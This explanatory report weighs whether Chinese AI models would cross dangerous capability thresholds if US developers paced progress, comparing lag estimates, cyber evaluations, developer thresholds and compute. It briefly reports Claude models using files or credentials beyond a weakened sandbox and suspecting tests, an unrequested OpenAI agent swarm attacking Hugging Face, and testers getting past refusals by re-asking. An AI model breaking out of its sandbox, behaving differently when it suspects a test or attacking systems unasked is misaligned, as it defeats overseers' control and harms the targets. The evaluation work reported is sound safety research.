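# Would a rival nation's unsafe AI project reach dangerous capability levels?

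## What does the question ask, and what counts as a dangerous level?

A few American companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems in the world, and some of the people who run them now want to slow down. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up, which he calls pacing. The usual reply is that if one country slows down, a rival will reach the same capabilities first, and without the safety work. In nearly every version, the country slowing down is the United States and the rival is China.

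ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common intuition that, if US AI slowed down, China would carry on at about the same rate until it took the lead. Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, unpaced projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". He went further in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In the same essay, though, he denied that his company's strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

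The argument is vague about where "there" is, and about who "they" are.

### Who the rival is

China is usually the rival in question, partly because its developers are close behind the American ones. Amodei puts the gap at six to 12 months in general, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The other reason is political. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, told a US House committee that AI from authoritarian countries will carry authoritarianism within it, whatever its developers would prefer.

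"China" is also shorthand for a state and several companies. Kyle Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, described both in testimony to Congress. The state runs national programmes such as AI Plus, which aims to put AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. The models come from firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Chan said that policymakers in Beijing are not aiming at artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building one. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that the firms have little incentive to exchange data with each other.

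So "China would carry on" contains at least two predictions: that several competing firms would keep paying for ever larger models, and that the state would allow or push them to do so.

### How models gain capabilities

A model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers, first by having the model predict huge amounts of text (pre-training) and then by teaching it to do tasks well (post-training). Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026.

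Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers need it to train models, to run experiments, and to run the finished product each time someone uses it. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that more compute has brought more capability fairly regularly for over a decade. But each further gain takes several times as much compute as the one before, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute loses less capability than one might expect.

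Most top American developers keep their weights private and sell access through servers they control, where they can watch for abuse and refuse requests. Many Chinese firms instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run on their own machines. The developer cannot take the weights back after releasing them.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does further research. Amodei believes that this began across the industry around the summer of 2026. In a race, it might turn a leader's head start of a few months into a very large gap in capability, but a follower that started the same process might also quickly pass several dangerous levels.

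### Five claims in one argument

Spelled out, the everyday argument makes five claims:

1. The rival would carry on if the leader slowed down.
2. Its systems would reach a danger threshold, meaning a stated level of capability at which a system could cause grave harm unless safeguards are in place.
3. They would reach it soon, or before the leader's systems did.
4. The rival's project would be unsafe, meaning that it would skip the testing, alignment and security work that makes such a system acceptably safe. (Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue what people intend.)
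5. By racing, the leader would prevent the harm or make it smaller.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the next, and even the first is open to doubt. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research partly to show China that the United States is serious, and would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless.

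Even if the rival carries on, it might never reach the threshold, because it runs short of chips or puts its effort elsewhere. Chan describes an industry more focused on cheap models, wide adoption and robots than on building the most capable system possible.

The rival project might also reach a dangerous level late, and for some dangers a delay helps a lot. A model that can break into well-defended software does less damage once defenders have used similar models to find and fix the vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has worked on this with Anthropic all year. One of Mozilla's engineers said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that each generation of Anthropic's Claude models has left fewer and subtler bugs to find. The engineer also said that Mythos 5.2, released in November, roughly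 doubled the previous version's discovery figures, so there were still bugs to find.

Knowing how early a project will reach a given level of capability is not enough to predict whether its system will behave safely. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed computing environment, and counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and the more capable Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The last figure deserves some caution because Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was facing a test more often than other recent Claude models did.

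Finally, a rival could be close, careless and dangerous, and racing still might not help. Racing helps only if it achieves something specific, such as building defences earlier or deterring an attack. It can also backfire, because followers can progress with fewer resources by training on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) and by borrowing methods the leader has already proved, so a faster leader gives them more to copy.

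People often use evidence for one claim to support another. Qian criticizes six popular arguments that China is winning, including one based on its large electricity supply. China does generate about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this is weak evidence that its firms can keep going and almost no evidence that a Chinese model can do a particular dangerous thing.

### Three kinds of danger

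What counts as a dangerous level depends on the harm. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) of the French Center for AI Safety sort AI risks by cause into misuse by people, misalignment of the systems themselves, and effects on society as a whole, including the concentration of power. The harms in the argument about rivals can be divided similarly into misuse in cyberattacks or weapons, loss of control, and a decisive military or political advantage. These harms require different capabilities and very different resources.

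The danger of misuse depends on a model's absolute capability. If a model can guide a person with modest training through making a known weapon, it can do so whether or not another country has a better one. Misuse requires only one trained model and enough chips to run it. A project that trails the leader can therefore become dangerous in this sense without ever taking the lead, and if it publishes its weights, it may be more dangerous than the leader. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked people from using its models for cyberattacks and for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). A developer can't block these uses when people run the model on their own computers.

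Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably correct or stop a system. Besides knowledge, this requires a system that can pursue a goal over many steps, evade monitoring and gain access to other machines. Compute also matters more here, because a developer with more chips can run more copies at once. Being ahead doesn't protect a country from this danger, and the leading country faces it first. The best-known warning came from there in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

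A decisive advantage is relative, because one state's AI has to be so much better than everyone else's, and so thoroughly built into its forces, that others cannot resist. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay in the series *Situational Awareness*, predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal lead in models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars. This is a good objection to fears about a lead of a few months, but it is weaker if self-improvement turns those months into a huge gap. Using AI to watch one's own citizens is easier and requires no lead over other states.

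Asking who reaches a dangerous level first therefore makes sense mainly for the military worry. For cyberattacks or engineered diseases, it is more useful to ask when the capability arrives and who can get access to it.

### How developers draw the line

The most concrete thresholds come from the developers. OpenAI has published a Preparedness Framework since December 2023. It sets out how the company tests models for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it requires before release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. A model reaches the framework's High level for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs*,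 a model reaches the much higher Critical level if it can find and exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers, in several hardened real-world critical systems, with no human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level objective.

Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a set of if-then commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain capability. Its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. In the documentation for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. CB-2 is the ability to functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. A developer reaches a separate threshold, for AI research,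 when AI assistance doubles the pace at which capabilities improve.

| Threshold | American model | What the developer declared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, cyber | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High from 5 February 2026, as a precaution |
| OpenAI: Critical, cyber | Astra | "Cannot rule out" on 7 August 2026; met on 1 September 2026 |
| Anthropic: CB-1 | Mythos 5 | Treated as having this level in June 2026 |
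| Anthropic: CB-2 | None | Not met by Mythos 5.2, November 2026 |
| Anthropic: AI research | Expected future models | Met, on 10 November 2026 |

The High date comes from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The Critical designation comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The CB-1 date marks when the label was formally applied more than a sudden change in capability. Anthropic had already said in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, that it could no longer clearly rule out a comparable level for Claude Opus 4.

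Anthropic's models seem closer to CB-2 than a plain "not met" suggests. In June Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". By November expert graders estimated that reproducing teams' work with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short, but complains that nobody has stated what score would have met the threshold.

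On 9 November Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold for AI research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a prospectus for investors, it announced that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reconciles the two by reading the first as a judgement about a single model and the second as a judgement about where the company expects its research to go. The policy allows for this, since it applies when Anthropic observes or expects the doubling. Mowshowitz thinks the released model should have counted as well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, though with a newer internal model.

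These companies write their own thresholds, judge their own models against them, and revise the wording. Anthropic clarified its definition for AI research in April 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists further updates in August to that threshold and to the one for novel weapons. OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework the same month, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. The companies also define their levels differently, so the labels alone cannot show which model is more dangerous. OpenAI has placed Astra at Critical, while Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2, its strongest model for cybersecurity engineering, has not reached the second tier of Anthropic's cyber scale.

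METR and the UK's AI Security Institute were among the outside bodies that tested Mythos 5.2 before release. In November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company began letting METR and three other organisations assess its work from inside. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. It agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish it, and relied partly on evidence that had appeared since. The companies still decide whether their models have reached their own thresholds. No such judgement exists for a Chinese model until somebody runs comparable tests on it, and those tests may not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's definitions.

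## How close are Chinese models to the American ones and to the danger thresholds?

Most estimates put the best Chinese models between four and nine months behind the best American ones. Much of the spread comes from differences in method. Public tests for dangerous capabilities mostly cover cyberattacks. They suggest that a Chinese model reached roughly the lower of OpenAI's two cyber levels in the summer of 2026, but they don't show one at the higher level. There is much less evidence on biological weapons and loss of control.

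The estimates measure the lag, or how many months ago the frontier (the most capable AI systems at a given time) first had the capability the follower has now.

### Seven months on average

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch measures it with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single number. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and its GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By this index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

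Epoch measures the lag on each day by taking the best Chinese score so far and counting back to the last day when the leading American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. The lag therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer sets a new national record, and then it drops. The longest lag came early, because no Chinese model surpassed GPT-4 until May 2024. The comparison ends in December 2025, when Chinese developers had gone eight months without passing OpenAI's o3.

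Even for a single model, the lag depends on where one starts counting. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 in Epoch's table, slightly better than GPT-5. Counting from GPT-5's release, it was eight months behind. But the American frontier did not move clearly beyond 151.6 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 in November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind if one counts from when it would last have been level with the frontier.

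### Why Epoch also has a figure of four months

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind closed models.

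China's four-month lag is shorter than the earlier seven-month figure but slightly longer than Epoch's earlier average for open-weight models, which was three months from January 2023 to October 2025. Whether the lag has shrunk therefore depends on which earlier figure is used for comparison.

The four-month figure is low because Epoch used a lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up. A model's index score depends on which benchmarks happen to be in the data, so Epoch measured this uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the benchmark results many times and recalculating every model's score each time. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, so a model that is probably worse can pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be strictly higher,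 the lag rose to six months.

The gap in points leads to a similar answer. Over the same period the best open-weight model was eight points behind the frontier on average. Epoch has put the frontier's recent growth at 14 to 15 points a year, so:

- 8 ÷ 15 = 0.53 years, or 6.4 months
- 8 ÷ 14 = 0.57 years, or 6.9 months

The eight-point gap therefore corresponds to six to seven months of progress. Epoch puts the gap at seven to 11 points, which would mean five and a half to nine and a half months. As a rough check, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about eight points higher than GPT-5 and came out eight and a half months later.

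Epoch suspects that the gap is larger than it estimated, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones.

### The government test of DeepSeek V4

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested several Chinese models, using some tasks that developers cannot see in advance. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones, and it reached the same conclusion about Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which would put it only about two months behind.

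CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of five subject areas. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek V4 has an even chance at some task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about three times out of four, and GPT-5.5 about twelve times out of thirteen.

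The results varied a lot by benchmark:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics contest) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (expert science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public software tasks) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
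| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek lags behind the American models on harder tasks and on tasks that developers have not been able to practise, although the first three rows alone would suggest that it had caught up. The mathematics contest can't separate the models, because even GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scores 93%.

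Developers can train towards a public benchmark without cheating outright, for instance by buying training data that resembles it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a commentary on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, calls subtle versions of this the industry standard at a remarkable number of companies, and mentions Anthropic's models too. CAISI's software results are ambiguous evidence that DeepSeek does this. DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by five points on the public test and 16 on the private one, but GPT-5.4 mini shows almost the same pattern, trailing by six points and 19. OpenAI may train towards the public test as well, or the private test may just separate strong models from weaker ones better.

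Developers also choose which results to publish. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. This makes its estimate of eight months more convincing than DeepSeek's implied two.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

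Two releases in the summer of 2026 convinced many people that Chinese models had almost caught up with American ones. In June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described as matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in agentic capabilities, the ability to carry out long tasks with little help. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the same month that the United States was only six to nine months ahead.

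Moonshot AI followed with Kimi K3 on 16 July. Two days later, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website.

Kimi K3's wider results were good but less dramatic. Moonshot published its scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that Kimi K3 outperformed Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. So even among the benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 failed to beat the best American model on about two-thirds. It came third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models across many tests.

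That is still an achievement. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the model that caused a similar stir in January 2025. They think that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. Qian, however, thinks that tests have consistently shown a lag over the past year, even though people keep saying that China is catching up or winning.

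### Small percentages and large lags

Percentages have made the gap look smaller than it is. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% on a ranking based on people's votes between two models' answers. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

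These figures are a poor measure of how far behind a model is in time, because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. The eight-point gap on Epoch's index was about 5% of the leading score but corresponded to six to seven months. On the same index, GPT-4 is 16% below GPT-5, although OpenAI released them 29 months apart. Voting has the further weakness that if people mostly ask for things both models do well, their votes reflect which style they prefer rather than which model can solve harder problems.

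Artificial Analysis's scores show how quickly such a gap can change. Using data up to 1 September, Mozilla found the best open-weight model three points behind the closed leader, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That gap of 18 points, or 28%, came a few weeks after China Daily's figure of 3%.

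Part of the widening is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the two sets of scores alone because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. Some of the new tests suit Chinese models less well, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. The Chinese models did not get worse, but American companies released much stronger models. On Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* was above what an earlier trend would have predicted.

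The second Tom's Hardware article estimates that the lag could grow to nine months as American companies make their models harder to copy and chips become harder to get. It also cites Epoch for a gap "in intelligence" of six to seven months between Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3, but that appears to be Epoch's figure for cyber capability alone.

### What release dates miss

Nearly all of these lags are times between public releases. But a company may finish a model months before releasing it, and the danger of loss of control begins when the company starts running the model internally.

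ChinaTalk notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models to themselves for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to Epoch's average, which would make the true lag nine months. The two months are the writer's own estimate. The nine-month total is within Amodei's range of six to 12 months, though Amodei runs Anthropic and wants tighter controls on China.

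If a Chinese company or ministry kept its best system secret, that system would also be missing from these indexes. The figures cover released models, so they are good evidence about China as a whole only if nobody there is holding back something much better.

### How far Chinese models have come in cyberattacks

Independent testers have published more about Chinese models' cyber capability than about any other danger. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open-weight and closed models using two kinds of test.

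The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak cryptography. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from ones for people with a technical background but little security experience to ones for experts with more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

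The second test, called The Last Ones, was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. To take it over, a model must complete a chain of 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber capability.

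Together these results gave a lag of four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to 10 months. The institute regards the network test as weaker evidence because the institute has fewer of those simulations. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

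A lag of four months means that American models had the Chinese models' present ability four months ago. Chinese models will match today's American models in another four months only if both keep improving at a steady rate, and in cyber the American models did not. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the models of February, before those jumps. UK AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether later open-weight models would make the same leap.

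UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading American models. The testers again used the simulated network, along with ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and measures how far it gets in turning each one into a working attack. At the last stage, the attacker can run any code on the target. The American averages below come partly from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

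| | ExploitBench score | Vulnerabilities taken to the last stage (of 41) | Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | Complete takeovers in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading American models | 76% | 20 | 28.5 | 6 or 7 for the best two |
| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 | 11 | None reported |

The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public versions of those models would help an attacker less than the table suggests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the test tasks.

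Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reached a similar conclusion with different tests. On a set of challenges, none of which GLM-5.2 had solved, Kimi K3 was much more reliable in long attacks that involve several systems and repeated setbacks. On Irregular's harder set, FrontierCyber, Kimi K3 made progress but had no verified solutions.

Kimi K3 came third in the world on a general index but did much worse at hacking. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, which refuse advanced requests about cyberattacks, so it would have had few examples of such attacks to learn from. This is only a hypothesis, but it would explain why a general index is a poor guide to a particular danger.

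Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a later comparison from Epoch, puts GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, six to seven months behind the best closed models. That is at the upper end of the British range, but the two estimates used different methods, so the difference may mean nothing.

### Have they crossed OpenAI's cyber levels?

Nobody has formally tested a Chinese model against OpenAI's definitions, but the comparisons above allow a reasonable guess. On the British institute's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High. Kimi K3 then outscored GLM-5.2 on both tests they shared.

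This is not proof, because OpenAI chose that label only as a precaution, and GLM-5.2 was weaker in the long network attack than on the short tasks. Kimi K3 completely took over The Last Ones once, but that simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path deliberately built in for the attacker, so the result doesn't show that Kimi K3 could automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The testers concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once someone directs it and gives it network access. So a Chinese model had probably come close to the High level by July 2026, and may have reached it.

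The Critical level is much further off. To reach it, a model must find unknown flaws by itself, and Kimi K3 could not complete an attack on any of the 41 flaws the testers gave it.

GLM-5.3 has since come closer. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues described in November, it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It did so by studying patches, the software maker's fixes for flaws, before they had reached users. A patch reveals where the flaw is, so this is easier than finding one without a patch and doesn't meet OpenAI's description of Critical. It is still a serious capability, because Firefox has more than 200 million users and anyone who copied the method would be attacking people who could not yet protect themselves by updating.

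A model's price and accessibility matter as much as its skill. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the British testers got past the refusals by asking again.

Running the largest models privately is harder. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's setup for running it requires 64 or more specialised chips, as Tom's Hardware reported in September. At that time, the best open-weight model that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. A criminal group or a government could rent enough hardware to run Kimi K3, but a lone attacker with a home computer would have to use a considerably weaker model.

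In the first half of 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted by Axios. The warning covers frontier AI in general and includes no measurements of Chinese models, so it can't establish which capability levels those models have reached.

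### Biological weapons and loss of control

None of the British and American evaluations described above tested whether a Chinese model can copy itself to other machines or help someone make a biological weapon. UK AISI says that its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities.

Chinese models may well lag less in biology than in hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as Opus 4.6 on CAISI's two science benchmarks, but 14 points lower on the hacking challenges. However, Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes guiding a novice through laboratory work, which is different from answering hard science questions.

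In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out a comparable level for Claude Opus 4, which scores 143 on Epoch's index of general ability. Less than a year later, Kimi K2.6 scored almost 152. Chinese models have therefore passed Opus 4 in general ability and may be dangerous in biology too. General scores don't settle the question, though, because a specific skill can fall far behind them, as it did with Kimi K3.

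Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, tested Chinese and American models for seven kinds of risk in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled release, and red for suspending development or release. The lab put no model in red. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most models belonged in yellow. For self-replication, it put most models in green and some reasoning models in yellow. These results are from July 2025, before Kimi K3 or DeepSeek V4 existed, and the zones do not correspond to OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds.

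A system's ability to work alone for a long time is also relevant to loss of control. METR measures this by the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's data and estimated that closed models manage tasks of eight to 12 hours, and that open-weight models reach that level about 4.4 months later. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. The ability to complete long tasks also doesn't show that a model would try to escape control, or that it could evade monitoring if it did.

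Anthropic's threshold for AI research is even harder for outsiders to apply, because they would need to know how much AI is speeding up the work inside Moonshot or DeepSeek. Benchmarks are only indirect evidence of this. On CAISI's private software test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, which suggests that in spring 2026 DeepSeek had a much weaker assistant for this kind of work than OpenAI did.

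## Does China have the computing power to get there?

China probably has enough computing power to train a model that crosses the thresholds for misuse, though later than the United States. It has far too little to match the United States in experiments or in the number of AI systems it can run. Most of China's computing power comes from American chips, so the US government has some control over how fast that computing power grows.

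### How large is the gap?

Estimates of the American advantage range from about three to one to 16 to one, and they differ mainly in what they count.

Most estimates of computing power compare whole countries. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, puts US AI compute at about nine times China's. In *Why America Wins*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated a smaller ratio, with the United States holding about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. It expected these shares to hold through 2027. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the shares at 77% and 12%.

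The lowest estimate comes from *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. It projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. The estimate counts weak and strong chips equally, and leaves out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

The Institute for Progress, another think tank, compared AI developers instead. According to ChinaTalk, the institute found that the top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* applies the same ratio to the two countries as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with the national estimates.

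| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | 3 to 1 |
| AI Futures Project | National shares of advanced chips, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | National shares of compute, 2025 | 6 to 1 |
| Parrack | National AI compute, 2026 | 9 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress, via ChinaTalk | Leading developers, including rented compute | 16 to 1 |
| Parrack | One leading American developer and one Chinese counterpart | 3.5 to 1 |

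The last two rows are difficult to reconcile. A ratio of 3.5 to one between single companies is compatible with nine to one between countries if the Chinese company has a much larger share of its country's chips. The company ratio doesn't fit well with 16 to one, so it is uncertain how far behind the best-equipped Chinese developer is.

The American lead may have grown since 2024, as the national figures seem to show, but those figures are estimates from different people using different methods. In April, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) guessed, with low confidence, that the overall gap had not changed much.

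Spending suggests the gap will not close soon. The AI Futures Project cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American ones did, and estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for them. At that price, a quarter of the money buys about 16% as much compute. The difference in private AI investment is larger, with $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). However, these figures exclude government money and cover much more than chips.

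### From a ratio to a delay

A ratio alone doesn't tell us how many months behind China should be. That also depends on how fast its compute is growing.

Suppose that the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower. Effective compute treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips, because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. If the follower's effective compute multiplies by g each year, then after t years it has grown by a factor of g^t. The follower reaches the leader's present level when g^t = R, so

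t = ln(R) / ln(g)

The table shows the result for two assumed growth rates. In the first, hardware grows fivefold a year and nothing else improves. In the second, better algorithms also triple the effect of each chip every year, so total growth is 15-fold a year.

| American advantage (R) | Hardware alone (g = 5) | Hardware and algorithms (g = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 9 months | 6 months |
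| 9 to 1 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 16 to 1 | 21 months | 12 months |

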